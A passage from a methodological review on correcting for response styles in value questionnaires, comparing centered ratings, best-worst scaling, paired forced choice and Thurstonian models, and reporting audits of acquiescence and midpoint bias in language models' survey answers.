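Centering can also make a correlation stronger, because it changes the question being asked:

covariance(value − mean rating, outcome) = covariance(value, outcome) − covariance(mean rating, outcome)

In the European sample, raw tradition ratings have a correlation of −.10 with health, while the mean rating has a correlation of +.14. Because people with higher mean ratings tend to report better health, subtracting the mean rating from tradition lowers tradition's correlation with health to −.22. People who rate tradition highly report only slightly worse health, but the difference is noticeable among those who rate it highly compared with their other values.

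Borg and Bardi's own example is the correlation between power and agreeableness, the personality trait of being kind and cooperative. In Parks-LeDuc, Feldman and Bardi's meta-analysis of 60 studies, which they cite, the correlation is −.57 in studies with centered ratings and −.25 in studies with raw ratings. The raw correlation means that agreeable people rate power somewhat lower. The centered correlation means that they rate it lower relative to their other values, which can happen even if their power ratings are no different. For example, if two people both rate power 3, but the more agreeable one has a mean rating of 4.5 and the other 3.5, their centered scores for power are −1.5 and −0.5.

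None of the 60 studies reported both kinds of scores, so part of the gap between −.57 and −.25 may come from differences between samples rather than from centering. The tradition and health figures are better evidence in this respect, since both come from the same people.

### Whether to correct for response styles

The disagreement over the mean rating is part of a wider debate about whether researchers should correct for response styles at all. He and Van de Vijver (2015), in *Self-presentation styles in self-reports*, recommend against correcting for them. They analyzed answers from a nationally representative Dutch sample at three points over five years and extracted one general factor for response styles (extreme, midpoint and socially desirable responding), one for personality, and one for the values in the Rokeach Value Survey, a separate value questionnaire. All three loaded positively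 on one underlying factor, which they interpret as a person's style of self-presentation. Its effects on the relationships between other variables were small and stable.

These results only partially support Borg and Bardi. The general value factor captures what all the value ratings share, much as the mean rating does, and here it is associated with response styles. That fits reading the mean as self-presentation at least as well as reading it as devotion to values. He and Van de Vijver's response style factor also leaves out acquiescence, the habit that centering removes most directly. In *A general response style factor*, He and Van de Vijver (2013) had studied acquiescence together with the other three styles in a multi-ethnic Dutch sample.

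Other research on differences between countries also treats response styles as more than error. *Response styles and personality traits* (He, Bartram and colleagues, 2014) reports that countries' response styles were systematically associated with their average personality profiles, and suggests that culture influences whether people amplify or moderate their answers. A meta-analysis co-written by van de Vijver and van Hemert offers preliminary evidence that acquiescence has a small but systematic effect on survey answers.

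Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, classified corrections by whether they adjust means, standard deviations or both, and by whether those statistics come from an individual, a group or a culture. Centering on a respondent's own mean is one such correction. Fischer reviewed studies in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* from 1970 to 2002 and found that corrections had become more common in the 1990s. After examining the statistical properties of corrected scores, he called the results based on them ambiguous.

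Leaving the ratings uncorrected can also mislead. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, imagine two groups in which the more often people cry, the less they laugh. If one group gives higher numbers to every question, combining the groups can hide this negative relationship or even make it look positive. Fischer and Milfont also point out that no objective indicator shows a person's true level on a psychological trait, so a researcher can't simply check whether a correction has brought the scores closer to the truth.

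### The reply from those who center

The mean rating and the first component are nearly identical, and Schwartz attributes both to scale use or acquiescence. Borg and Bardi quote him as denying that the first factor is "a substantive common factor". His argument from trade-offs doesn't depend on this interpretation, and Borg and Bardi's own table gives the argument some support. Raw and centered tradition scores predict attendance at religious services almost equally well (.27 and .26), while the mean rating hardly predicts it (.07). Centering reduces predictive power only slightly for behavior that serves some values at the expense of others.

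Correcting for acquiescence clearly helped in one personality study. The usual model describes personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg (2010), in *The measurement equivalence of Big-Five factor markers for persons with different levels of education*, looked for this structure in two large samples representative of German adults. It was clear among highly educated people and blurry among the less educated. After they controlled for acquiescence, the five-factor model held at all levels of education. Borg later argued for keeping the mean in value research.

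The personality result doesn't directly apply to the PVQ. Big Five questionnaires often include statements from both ends of a trait, such as being outgoing and being shy, so the mean over such pairs contains little information about personality. The PVQ has no reversed items, so its mean reflects both agreement bias and the values respondents hold.

Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, used a small simulation to test when centered and raw scores are biased. Centering tended to increase bias when the values correlated positively with each other or with the common factor. Raw scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the specific values, and when the values correlated negatively with each other. In the journal version (2021), Rudnev reports that centering gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor, except when the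 values were consistently and positively correlated.

The simulation explains why both sides can cite reasonable evidence. The case for centering is stronger when respondents have a strong habit of agreeing and their values really compete. If people who care about one value tend to care about the others as well, raw scores may be closer to the truth. Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible and that researchers need an explicit theory of what the common factor represents in their setting.

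### What a language model's mean rating could stand for

A language model's high mean rating could have at least four explanations. The model could consistently treat many values as important, agree with any statement, prefer answers that sound admirable, or be responding to an instruction to care strongly about something.

Adding items could help separate these tendencies. One could be a reversed portrait for power, such as a person to whom wealth means nothing, and another a reversed portrait for benevolence, such as a person who doesn't care whether others are doing well. A third could describe something neutral, such as a person who usually sits by the window on trains. The table shows how each tendency should change the ratings of these items, based on deductions from the definitions rather than experimental findings.

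| What raises the mean rating | Reversed power | Reversed benevolence | Neutral portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General endorsement of values | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Agreement with any statement | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Preference for admirable answers | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Instruction to care strongly about all values | Falls | Falls | No change |

*Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?*, a critique of such corrections in research on national cultures, also recommends items with opposite meanings as a better way to detect and correct acquiescence. With enough of them, a researcher could estimate how much of a change comes from agreement. Suppose a prompt changes the ratings of ordinary portraits by F points on average and those of reversed portraits by R points. If agreement adds a points to both, while stronger endorsement adds e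 points to the ordinary portraits and subtracts e from the reversed ones, then:

F = a + e and R = a − e, so a = (F + R) / 2 and e = (F − R) / 2

If ratings of the ordinary portraits rise by 1.2 points and ratings of the reversed ones fall by 0.4, agreement accounts for 0.4 points of the rise and endorsement for 0.8. This calculation is valid only if both tendencies affect the two kinds of portraits equally, the ends of the scale don't limit the changes in ratings, and the model understands the negations. The reversed portraits must also cover a range of values, because a preference for admirable answers would otherwise distort the estimate.

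General endorsement and an instruction to care strongly produce the same pattern in the table, so a researcher has to change the prompt to tell them apart. If the high ratings disappear without the instruction, the instruction caused them. The researcher could also replace tradition with something the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as by asking the model to answer as someone for whom chess is very important. If the mean rating rises as much as it did with tradition, the emphatic wording is a more likely cause than tradition.

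If a model followed an instruction to care strongly about every value, all its ratings would rise together, and centering would hide the change.

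## The case for asking for comparisons instead of ratings

A respondent who rates everything 5 may hold many strong values or may agree easily, and neither centering the ratings nor keeping the mean shows which. Some researchers therefore ask people which of two portraits is more like them, or which of five values matters most, so that respondents can't endorse everything.

The earlier formula for scale use, rating = a + b × t, shows why comparisons help. A respondent who weighs two values compares a + b × t1 with a + b × t2. The shift a is the same on both sides, so it can't affect which is larger, and neither can the stretch b as long as it is positive.

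### Four formats

In a full ranking, the respondent puts all the items in order. Suppose one person would rate benevolence, self-direction, conformity and power 6, 5, 4 and 3, a second would rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a third 6, 4, 3 and 1. All three would give the same ranking. Ranking four items is easy, but *Chinese Consumers' Preferences for Attributes of Fresh Milk* warns that the task can exhaust respondents as the list grows.

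Best-worst scaling divides the list into small sets. From each set, the respondent picks only the most and the least important item. Soutar (2021), in *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things*, credits the method to Jordan Louviere, who invented it in 1988, and gives the usual score:

best-worst score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

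With four values in sets of three, each value appears three times. A respondent might choose as follows:

| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, self-direction, conformity | Benevolence | Conformity |
| Benevolence, self-direction, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Benevolence, conformity, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Self-direction, conformity, power | Self-direction | Power |

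Benevolence scores 3/3 = +1, self-direction +0.33, conformity −0.33 and power −1. If the respondent had picked conformity as most important in the last set, self-direction and conformity would both score 0, self-direction because the respondent never chose it as most or least important, and conformity because the respondent chose it once as each.

Paired forced choice presents two statements at a time, such as "It is important to them to make their own decisions" and "It is important to them to live in safe surroundings". In the simple version, the respondent only picks one, while the graded version also records how strongly they prefer it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses a seven-point scale on which 1 means that the left statement is much more accurate and 7 means that the right one is. An answer of 2 expresses a clear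 preference for the left statement, which the simple version would record only as "left".

In a Q-sort, the respondent distributes statements over columns that each hold a set number. With nine statements and five columns scored from −2 to +2, the quotas might be 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Someone who finds all nine statements important must still put one at −2, so that score means "least important of the nine", not "unimportant". *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 moral statements and nine columns from −4 to +4, with quotas of 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8. People sort the statements on a screen, while a language model ranks all 140 and a script puts the first eight at +4, the next twelve at +3 and so on. Because the quotas are fixed, every completed sort, by a person or a model, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14.

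The formats differ in how much of a respondent's scale use they remove:

| Format | Removes the overall level? | Removes a preference for the ends of the scale? | What the spread of the item scores reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Yes | Yes | Only the number of items |
| Best-worst scaling | Yes | Yes | How consistently the respondent chooses |
| Pairs, simple | Yes | Yes | How consistently the respondent chooses |
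| Pairs, graded | Yes | No | Consistency, strength of preference and use of the scale |
| Q-sort | Yes | Yes | Only the quotas |

The graded version is the exception because it brings back a scale. One respondent may mark 1 or 7 for every pair, and another with the same preferences may stay between 3 and 5. In all of the formats, the choices alone don't show whether the respondent cares about any of the values.

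### A best-worst survey for the refined values

The main example of a comparative value questionnaire comes from *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach* (2019), by Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, including Schwartz and Louviere. Support for the nineteen refined values had until then depended on a single instrument, the PVQ-RR, and the team wanted to know whether the theory held with a different method. They also tested a twentieth value, animal welfare.

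Woltin and Sneddon's *Associations Between Personal Values and Regulatory Focus* describes a survey that arranges 21 items in 21 sets of five. Each item appears in five sets, with four different items each time, so it appears with each of the other 20 items exactly once.

This design gets a lot of information from a few choices. A respondent who picks the best and worst of five items ranks the best above the other four and the worst below the middle three. That settles seven of the ten pairs in the set and leaves only the order of the middle three unknown. Over 21 sets, the respondent makes 42 choices and settles 147 of the 210 possible pairs.

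With five appearances per item, the best-worst score can take eleven values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.2. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) prefer a score based on the square root of the ratio of best to worst choices, which runs from 0.25 to 4.00 and has 20 points. The ratio makes finer distinctions. An item chosen three times as best and once as worst has the same difference between best and worst choices (2) as one chosen twice as best and never as worst, but a different ratio.

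Lee and colleagues ran three studies with 784, 439 and 383 people. The results supported both the refined theory and the new value. In the third study, they compared the survey with the PVQ-RR and with reports of everyday behavior that expresses each value. They concluded that the instruments give similar results for the same value and distinguish between different values, and that people's answers change little when they retake the survey.

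Lake and colleagues checked whether people choose consistently within one sitting. Of 2,875 Australian adults, 92 percent picked at least one item as most important in at least four of the five sets in which it appeared. Someone choosing at random would do this at most about 14 percent of the time. The team used forced choice only for values. They measured personality with ratings of items, half of which were reversed, and centered the ratings to remove acquiescence.

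### How the results compare with ratings

Woltin and Sneddon measured values in one sample with a version of the PVQ-21 that had an extra universalism item, and in another with the best-worst survey. The table shows the average scores, with ranks in parentheses.

| Value | Centered PVQ, 795 people | Best-worst, 1,932 people |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.65 (1) | 0.47 (1) |
| Security | 0.52 (2) | 0.33 (2) |
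| Universalism | 0.44 (3) | 0.16 (3) |
| Self-direction | 0.40 (4) | 0.11 (4) |
| Tradition | 0.11 (5) | −0.23 (8) |
| Conformity | −0.02 (6) | −0.13 (7) |
| Hedonism | −0.29 (7) | 0.09 (5) |
| Stimulation | −0.62 (8) | −0.02 (6) |
| Achievement | −0.70 (9) | −0.36 (9) |
| Power | −0.94 (10) | −0.53 (10) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is .89, although the columns come from different respondents. Tradition shifts the most between them, and it is the value that the PVQ measured least reliably in this sample, with an alpha of only .30.

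However, group averages reveal little about individuals. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, a study of how people judge faces, found that best-worst scaling and ratings gave almost identical results for groups. For individual participants, best-worst scores predicted preferences in another task better than ratings did, and were more stable on a second test.

*An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* compares ratings with best-worst choices more directly. Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned 202 people to Schwartz's older rating survey and 404 to an early best-worst survey of the ten values, then asked both groups about twenty behaviors, two for each value. If a survey separates the values well, each value should correlate mostly with its own behaviors. The table counts the statistically significant correlations between values and other values'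 behaviors.

| Scores | With behaviors of other values | Excluding neighboring values |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 86 | 55 |
| Ratings corrected for each respondent's means | 20 | 7 |
| Best-worst | 28 | 8 |

Best-worst scores did much better than raw ratings and about as well as corrected ones. The group that used them was twice as large, which makes weak correlations more likely to reach significance, so the difference between 28 and 20 means little. Lee, Soutar and Louviere argue that their method achieves this without losing the information that correcting ratings removes. But that information is the respondent's overall level, which the best-worst survey never records.

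They also report that the order of the values on a map matched Schwartz's circle better with best-worst scores (.99) than with raw ratings (.73). Some of this advantage may arise because each respondent's best-worst scores always sum to zero, as centered ratings do, which favors a circular arrangement. The scores sum to zero because every set adds one best and one worst choice.

The same arithmetic weakens one of Soutar's arguments. He compared ratings and best-worst choices for ten ways professional firms present themselves to clients. Both methods put the ten in a similar order (.88). All 45 correlations between the ratings were positive, from .14 to .75, and a single factor explained 43 percent of the variance. The best-worst correlations ranged from −.31 to .14, and the largest factor explained 17 percent. Soutar concludes that best-worst scaling overcomes acquiescence. But if ten scores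 sum to zero and vary about equally, their average correlation has to be −.11. A general factor would disappear from the best-worst scores whether it came from a habit of agreeing or from managers who sincerely considered all ten important.

Soutar also argues that best-worst choices are better than ratings for finding groups of people with similar values. In samples from China and the United States, ratings mainly separated people who rated every value high from people who rated every value low, while best-worst choices produced four groups with different priorities. But Lee, Soutar and colleagues, in *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities*, found very similar sets of four groups with both methods.

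### What counting choices can't compare

Like centered ratings, counts of choices are ipsative. Suppose we could measure the true strength of two values on a scale where the average person is at 0. Carla is at 1.0 for self-direction and 0.5 for security, and David is at 0.0 and −0.5. Both prefer self-direction to security by the same margin, so they should make the same choices and get the same scores, although Carla cares more about both values.

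The scores can even reverse the order of two people. If David's strength for security were 0.2, he would choose security over self-direction and score higher on security than Carla, although he would care about it less (0.2 against 0.5). Okada and colleagues conclude that such counts don't support valid comparisons between respondents.

If behavior follows trade-offs, as Schwartz argues, this reversal is not a defect, because David would be more likely than Carla to give up some independence for safety. The counts are misleading only if a researcher takes them to show who cares more about security.

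Choices also can't show whether a respondent has any values. For *The effect of similarity between owner's values and their perceptions*, Sneddon, Ye and Lee (2022) asked 1,122 dog and cat owners to complete a best-worst survey on behalf of their pets. The cats' top value was hedonism, at 0.45, and power scored −0.42. The ten values formed roughly the expected circle. The owners presumably drew on their ideas about cats and their knowledge of how values go together. A forced-choice questionnaire produces a complete profile even in such a case, because respondents can't answer "none of these matters".

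### Thurstonian item response theory

Researchers can learn more from choices by modeling how respondents make them. Item response theory models estimate a hidden characteristic from answers while allowing for differences between items. The version for comparisons is named after L. L. Thurstone, who proposed a theory of comparative judgment in the 1920s. *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, adapts it to questionnaires that measure several characteristics at once. Okada and colleagues use a graded version, which works in four steps.

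First, each statement has a latent utility for each respondent, which is how strongly the statement appeals to that person:

utility = discrimination × strength of the value

The discrimination expresses how closely the statement depends on the value. It is positive for an ordinary statement and negative for a reversed one.

Second, the answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

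signal = (utility of the right statement − utility of the left statement) / √2

The √2 is there because the difference between two equally uncertain utilities varies √2 times as much as either one alone.

Third, the signal determines the probability of each answer. With a simple choice, this is:

probability of choosing right = 1 / (1 + e^−(signal − threshold))

The threshold allows for one statement being more popular among respondents than the other. A seven-point answer needs six thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent points.

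Fourth, a program estimates the strengths, discriminations and thresholds together, choosing the values that best fit all respondents' answers. The discriminations and thresholds are the same for everyone, which puts the respondents' strengths on a common scale.

Carla and David illustrate what is needed to tell people apart with the model. The example assumes discriminations of 1 or −1 and thresholds of 0. The left statement is always about making one's own decisions. The right statement is about either wanting safe surroundings or, in reversed form, worrying little about danger.

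| Right statement | Carla's signal | Carla chooses right | David's signal | David chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants safe surroundings | (0.5 − 1.0) / √2 = −0.35 | 41% | (−0.5 − 0.0) / √2 = −0.35 | 41% |
| Worries little about danger | (−0.5 − 1.0) / √2 = −1.06 | 26% | (0.5 − 0.0) / √2 = 0.35 | 59% |

The first pair can't distinguish them, because raising both strengths by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. The second pair can, because caring more about security makes the reversed statement less appealing, so the signal depends on the sum of the two strengths. The keying of the statements, meaning whether they are ordinary or reversed, therefore matters a great deal.

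Pairs of ordinary statements contain some information about the overall level if their discriminations differ, but usually not much. With discriminations of 1.2 and 0.8, raising both strengths by one point changes the size of the signal by only 0.28, compared with 1.41 in the mixed pair above. The PVQ has no reversed portraits, so a researcher who just paired its existing items would learn little about how much respondents care overall.

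Each pair should also combine statements about different values. If both statements measured security with equal discriminations, their utilities would always be the same, and we would learn nothing about the respondent from the choice.

How well this works depends heavily on the questionnaire's design. Brown's *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data* tested the model in simulations and with real participants. The estimated scores reproduced the latent characteristics well when the questionnaire followed the recommended design guidelines.

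Even then, the common scale is relative to the sample, so a strength of 0 means average among these respondents, not indifference. The method also needs many respondents, or discriminations and thresholds from an earlier study. A single language model answering the questionnaire once before and once after steering doesn't supply enough data, which is one reason Okada and colleagues have each model answer as 50 personas.

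### Matching statements for desirability

Making respondents choose removes agreement bias, but it doesn't by itself remove the wish to look good. Someone who has to choose between helping others and being rich can choose helping others for the sake of appearances. Suppose a respondent adds a bonus to each utility in proportion to how admirable the statement sounds:

utility = discrimination × strength + w × desirability

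The weight w measures how much the respondent wants to make a good impression. In a comparison, the difference between the utilities now includes an extra term:

w × (desirability of the right statement − desirability of the left statement)

If the two statements are equally desirable, this term is zero for any w. Desirability matching therefore removes the term, just as the shift a cancels, except that the researcher has to choose suitable pairs.

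Okada and colleagues did this for the Big Five personality traits. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 statements from 1 to 9 on how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, and checked the ratings against norms from human raters. An optimization program then formed 30 pairs of statements, each pair drawn from two different traits. It first minimized the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the overall mismatch while balancing the traits and the keying. The largest gap in the final questionnaire is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03.

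Matching and keying can conflict. A reversed statement for benevolence, such as not caring how others are doing, sounds bad next to almost any ordinary portrait, so a mixed pair that contains it would mostly measure w. It would have to be paired with something about as unflattering, perhaps a portrait of someone who wants to control others. A reversed statement for power, such as caring little about money, is easier to pair because it sounds about as admirable as many ordinary ones.

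Values may also be harder to match for desirability than personality traits. If nearly everyone finds helping others more admirable than wealth, only unusual wording will make the two sound equally admirable. A writer could describe power as having the means to get things done, but the item might then measure a slightly different value.

### Ties, effort and position

One objection to forced choice is that it turns ties into differences. In a full ranking, someone who cares equally about benevolence and universalism must put one above the other. Best-worst scaling keeps this artificial difference small. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, two items that tie for most important appear together in only one set. The respondent picks one of them there and picks each of them in its other four sets. Their scores are then 1.0 and 0.8, which is the smallest difference the method can record. Graded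 pairs let the respondent choose the midpoint, and the Q-sort by Zheng and colleagues has respondents place 28 statements in the middle column without ordering them.

Another objection is that comparisons take more effort. Twenty-one items make 210 pairs, too many for most surveys, and the best-worst survey needs 42 choices where a rating scale needs 21 answers. In the comparison by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, people who answered the best-worst version finished 12 minutes sooner on average, but they had eleven sets while the rating survey had 57 items. The result shows that a best-worst survey can be short, but it doesn't show that choosing is quicker than rating. A language model doesn't get tired, though more comparisons require longer prompts or more prompts.

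Position is a more serious concern for models. A tendency to choose whatever comes first can distort comparisons as badly as a tendency to agree distorts ratings. The best-worst survey has some protection because it uses a Youden design, in which every item appears once in each of the five positions. If the items are shown in that order, a respondent who always marks the first item as most important and the last as least important will choose every item once as best and once as worst. Every item will then score zero, so the habit won't look like a preference for particular values.

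With graded pairs, a researcher can present each pair in both orders. Let d be the respondent's real preference for statement B over statement A, in points on the seven-point scale, and let p be a pull toward the left side. The two answers are then:

A on the left: 4 + d − p

B on the left: 4 − d − p

The preference score d is half the difference between the answers, and the position score p is 4 minus their average. If a model answers 2 with A on the left and 4 with B on the left, d is −1 and p is 1, so it slightly prefers A and tends to favor whichever option is on the left. If it answers 1 both times, d is 0 and p is 3. The model may have no preference, or it may have one that doesn't show because the pull to the left is strong enough to put both answers at the end of the scale.

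## Whether language models agree too much or overuse parts of the scale

Most of the language models that researchers have tested agree with questionnaire items only slightly more than people do, some agree less, and nearly all avoid the ends of the scale. If training to be helpful instead made models agree strongly with every item, every raw score would be too high by a similar amount, and centering would correct most of the error.

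### Agreement and the word "yes"

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) were the first to test explicitly whether models share people's acquiescence, along with four other biases known from human surveys. Rewording a question changed the models' answers, but not in a consistently human-like way, and some rewordings that don't affect people's answers did affect the models'. The study is now mostly of historical interest, since it tested models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3 and only 176 of its questions concerned acquiescence.

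Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also objects to how Tjuatja and colleagues reworded choices between two options as questions beginning with "wouldn't you say" or "don't you agree". Even people can be unsure what "yes" means in reply to such a question, so the answers may not measure agreement.

Braun therefore separated agreement from the word "yes". The material was 7,602 questions about legal documents in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Five models answered each question in five wordings, every time in a new conversation:

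- The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void".
- The plain wording asked whether the clause is valid, to be answered with "yes" or "no".
- The agreement wording asked "do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- The negated wording began with "don't you agree".
- The disagreement wording asked "do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so that "no" meant the clause is valid.

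In English, all five models were less likely to call a clause valid, or to choose the equivalent first option in other tasks, when asked a yes/no question. Compared with the neutral wording, the plain wording raised the number of answers for the second option by 31 to 203 percent. Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but in no consistent direction.

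Braun's counts support only part of this conclusion. For the disagreement wording, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option under the neutral wording, although "no" now means the first option. The table shows the English results as percentages of 3,394 questions. A model that judged every clause the same way under both wordings would answer "yes" to exactly one of the two opposed questions for each clause, so the last column would be 50.

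| Model | First option, neutral | "Yes", plain | "Yes", agree | "Yes", disagree | Average of agree and disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 59 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 57 | 49 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes" in this comparison, and GPT-4o is almost balanced. The totals imply that Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both opposed questions at least 1,020 times. The same calculation gives averages of 53 to 81 percent in Polish and 43 to 67 percent in German. The lean toward "yes" may not be agreement, because the instruction named "yes" before "no", and a model that tends to pick the first option would show the same lean.

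The firmer result is that models accepted a claim less often when the question stated it than when they chose between two labels. Some of the added rejections were right. The questions have correct answers, and with the yes/no wording several models rejected many clauses they had wrongly accepted before. A value portrait has no correct answer, and its six options run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so a tendency tied to the word "no" might not carry over to it.

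### Thirty-seven models and a set of balanced items

Rating scales that include reversed items measure agreement bias more directly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models rate 68 statements about attitudes to change, engagement with change, work engagement and job performance. Each model answered as each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, whose profiles gave details such as age, education, position and sector. The paper compares these answers with those of the 263 employees in the original survey. Because the statements are about work, the results show how models use a rating scale rather than how they rate values.

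Two of the four scales contain both ordinary and reversed statements. One of the reversed statements is "I usually resist new ideas", which counts against a positive attitude to change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescaled the answers on these two scales to run from 0 to 1, without inverting the reversed items, and calculated:

agreement index = (mean of ordinary items + mean of reversed items) / 2

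Like the balanced scales that He and colleagues used, the index mainly measures the tendency to agree. On average, the models scored 0.24 human standard deviations above the employees, and 29 of the 37 models scored higher than the employees. If the index is roughly normally distributed, the average model agrees more than about 59 percent of people do.

The table shows some individual results as differences from the human sample. The spread is the standard deviation of a respondent's answers over all 68 items.

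| Model | Agreement (human SDs) | Endpoint answers (percentage points) | Midpoint answers (percentage points) | Spread (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | +1.26 | −26 | +29 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.89 | −23 | +10 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.69 | −24 | +17 | −0.39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | +0.42 | −12 | +9 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.24 | −15 | +6 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.09 | −23 | +13 | −0.35 |
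| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.36 | −27 | +27 | −0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.54 | −26 | +23 | −0.44 |
| Average of all 37 | +0.24 | −22 | +17 | −0.40 |

Models' tendency to agree differs by developer. All six of Anthropic's Claude models agreed less than the employees did, by 0.13 to 0.54 standard deviations, while OpenAI's four GPT-5 models agreed more, by 0.21 to 0.89. A correction that assumes a fixed amount of excess agreement would therefore make some models look worse than they would without it.

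All 37 models chose the endpoints less often than people, chose the midpoint more often and gave answers that varied less. The average spread within a respondent was 0.79 points for the models, compared with 1.19 for the employees, even though the prompt told the models to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added that instruction because several models settled on the middle option in pilot runs. They report that neither a further instruction against bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap to the human data.

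The models' answers depended at least partly on what the items said. In the 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested repeatedly, answers to ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated, as they should be. Most models also gave similar answers when asked again. Over 20 repetitions with 30 profiles, the median reliability was .87, where 1 means identical answers, so averaging over more runs would not remove the tendencies to agree too much or overuse parts of the scale.

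The audit also illustrates why a mean rating is a poor measure of agreement. The models' average answer over the whole questionnaire was 0.49 points lower than the employees', even though the models agreed slightly more on the balanced items. A researcher who had only the overall mean, as researchers using the PVQ do, would have concluded that the models tend to disagree.

One possible cause of the narrow spread is that the models answered all 68 items in a single reply. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model which chooses 4 for one positive statement tends to choose 4 again for similar ones. They did not test this directly. In a smaller experiment with five models, they split the questionnaire into twelve separate requests. This changed the scores, most of all for Llama 4 Maverick, but they did not report whether the spread widened. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to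 English also moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the same request did.

### Separating agreement from misread negations

An average over ordinary and reversed items can hide how models answer each type. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the comparison to 47 models that write their answers and 14 "decision models". A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of ordered options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

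The table shows differences from the employees on the agreement index, measured in human standard deviations. The last column is the average answer to ordinary items minus the average answer to reversed items. Each entry for the median model is a median calculated separately, so the entries don't combine exactly.

| Respondent | Agreement index | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Gap between ordinary and reversed |
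|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Median of 47 writing models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing | +0.53 | −0.66 | +1.71 | 1.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision version | +1.48 | +0.78 | +2.18 | 1.45 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 | 1.05 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 0.21 |
| Clef Omni | −0.27 | −0.96 | +0.41 | 1.44 |

The median writing model agreed less than people with ordinary statements and more with reversed ones. A general habit of agreeing would have raised agreement with both. A tendency to answer closer to the middle of the scale explains the pattern better. If people average 4.0 on the ordinary items and 2.0 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, a model whose answers are only 60 percent as far from the midpoint would average 3.6 and 2.4. The gap between the two means would shrink from 2.0 to 1.2, but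 their average would stay at 3.0 and the agreement index would not change. A less favorable view of change could also lower the first mean and raise the second, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that scale use is the cause.

Solar Decide Flash is the clearest case of real acquiescence, since it agreed far more than people did with both regular and reversed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 has a similar acquiescence index, but because it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Its average score for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees. For this model and four other decision models, almost all of the apparent agreement comes from reversed items, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute to misreading rather than a tendency to agree.

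This problem affects anyone who adds reversed portraits to the PVQ to measure agreement, because the formula in which agreement accounts for (F + R) / 2 of a change assumes that the model understands negations. Applied to Microsoft-Decision-1, the formula would indicate a strong tendency to agree, although the model agreed with unreversed statements slightly less than people did. A researcher should first check a few reversed items whose answers are easy to predict.

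The two GPT-6 Luna rows show that agreement can also depend on how a researcher obtains the answers. The decision version had almost three times the excess agreement of the writing version. The format may not fully explain this difference, because the versions also differed in their prompts and sampling, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not verify that both services run the same underlying model.

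Turning a model's probabilities into a single answer can also produce central ratings. If a model assigns probabilities of .4 to 1, .2 to 3 and .4 to 5, its expected rating is 3, although each endpoint is twice as likely as the middle. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared rounding the expected rating with drawing one option at random according to the probabilities. On a measure where 1 means the models' answers have the same distribution as people's, rounding scored .59 to .78 and drawing scored .83 to .96. Expected ratings may therefore make a model look more moderate than its probabilities imply.

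Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. For the eleven writing models released after the first audit, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the spread of answers to a typical item across the 100 profiles was 46 percent of the human spread, compared with 56 percent for the older models. The difference between newer and older models is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The spread also reflects both scale use and how well a model distinguishes between people, because a model that answers each item similarly for every profile will have a small spread even if it uses the whole scale across items.

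### How a habit of central answers can pass for shared values

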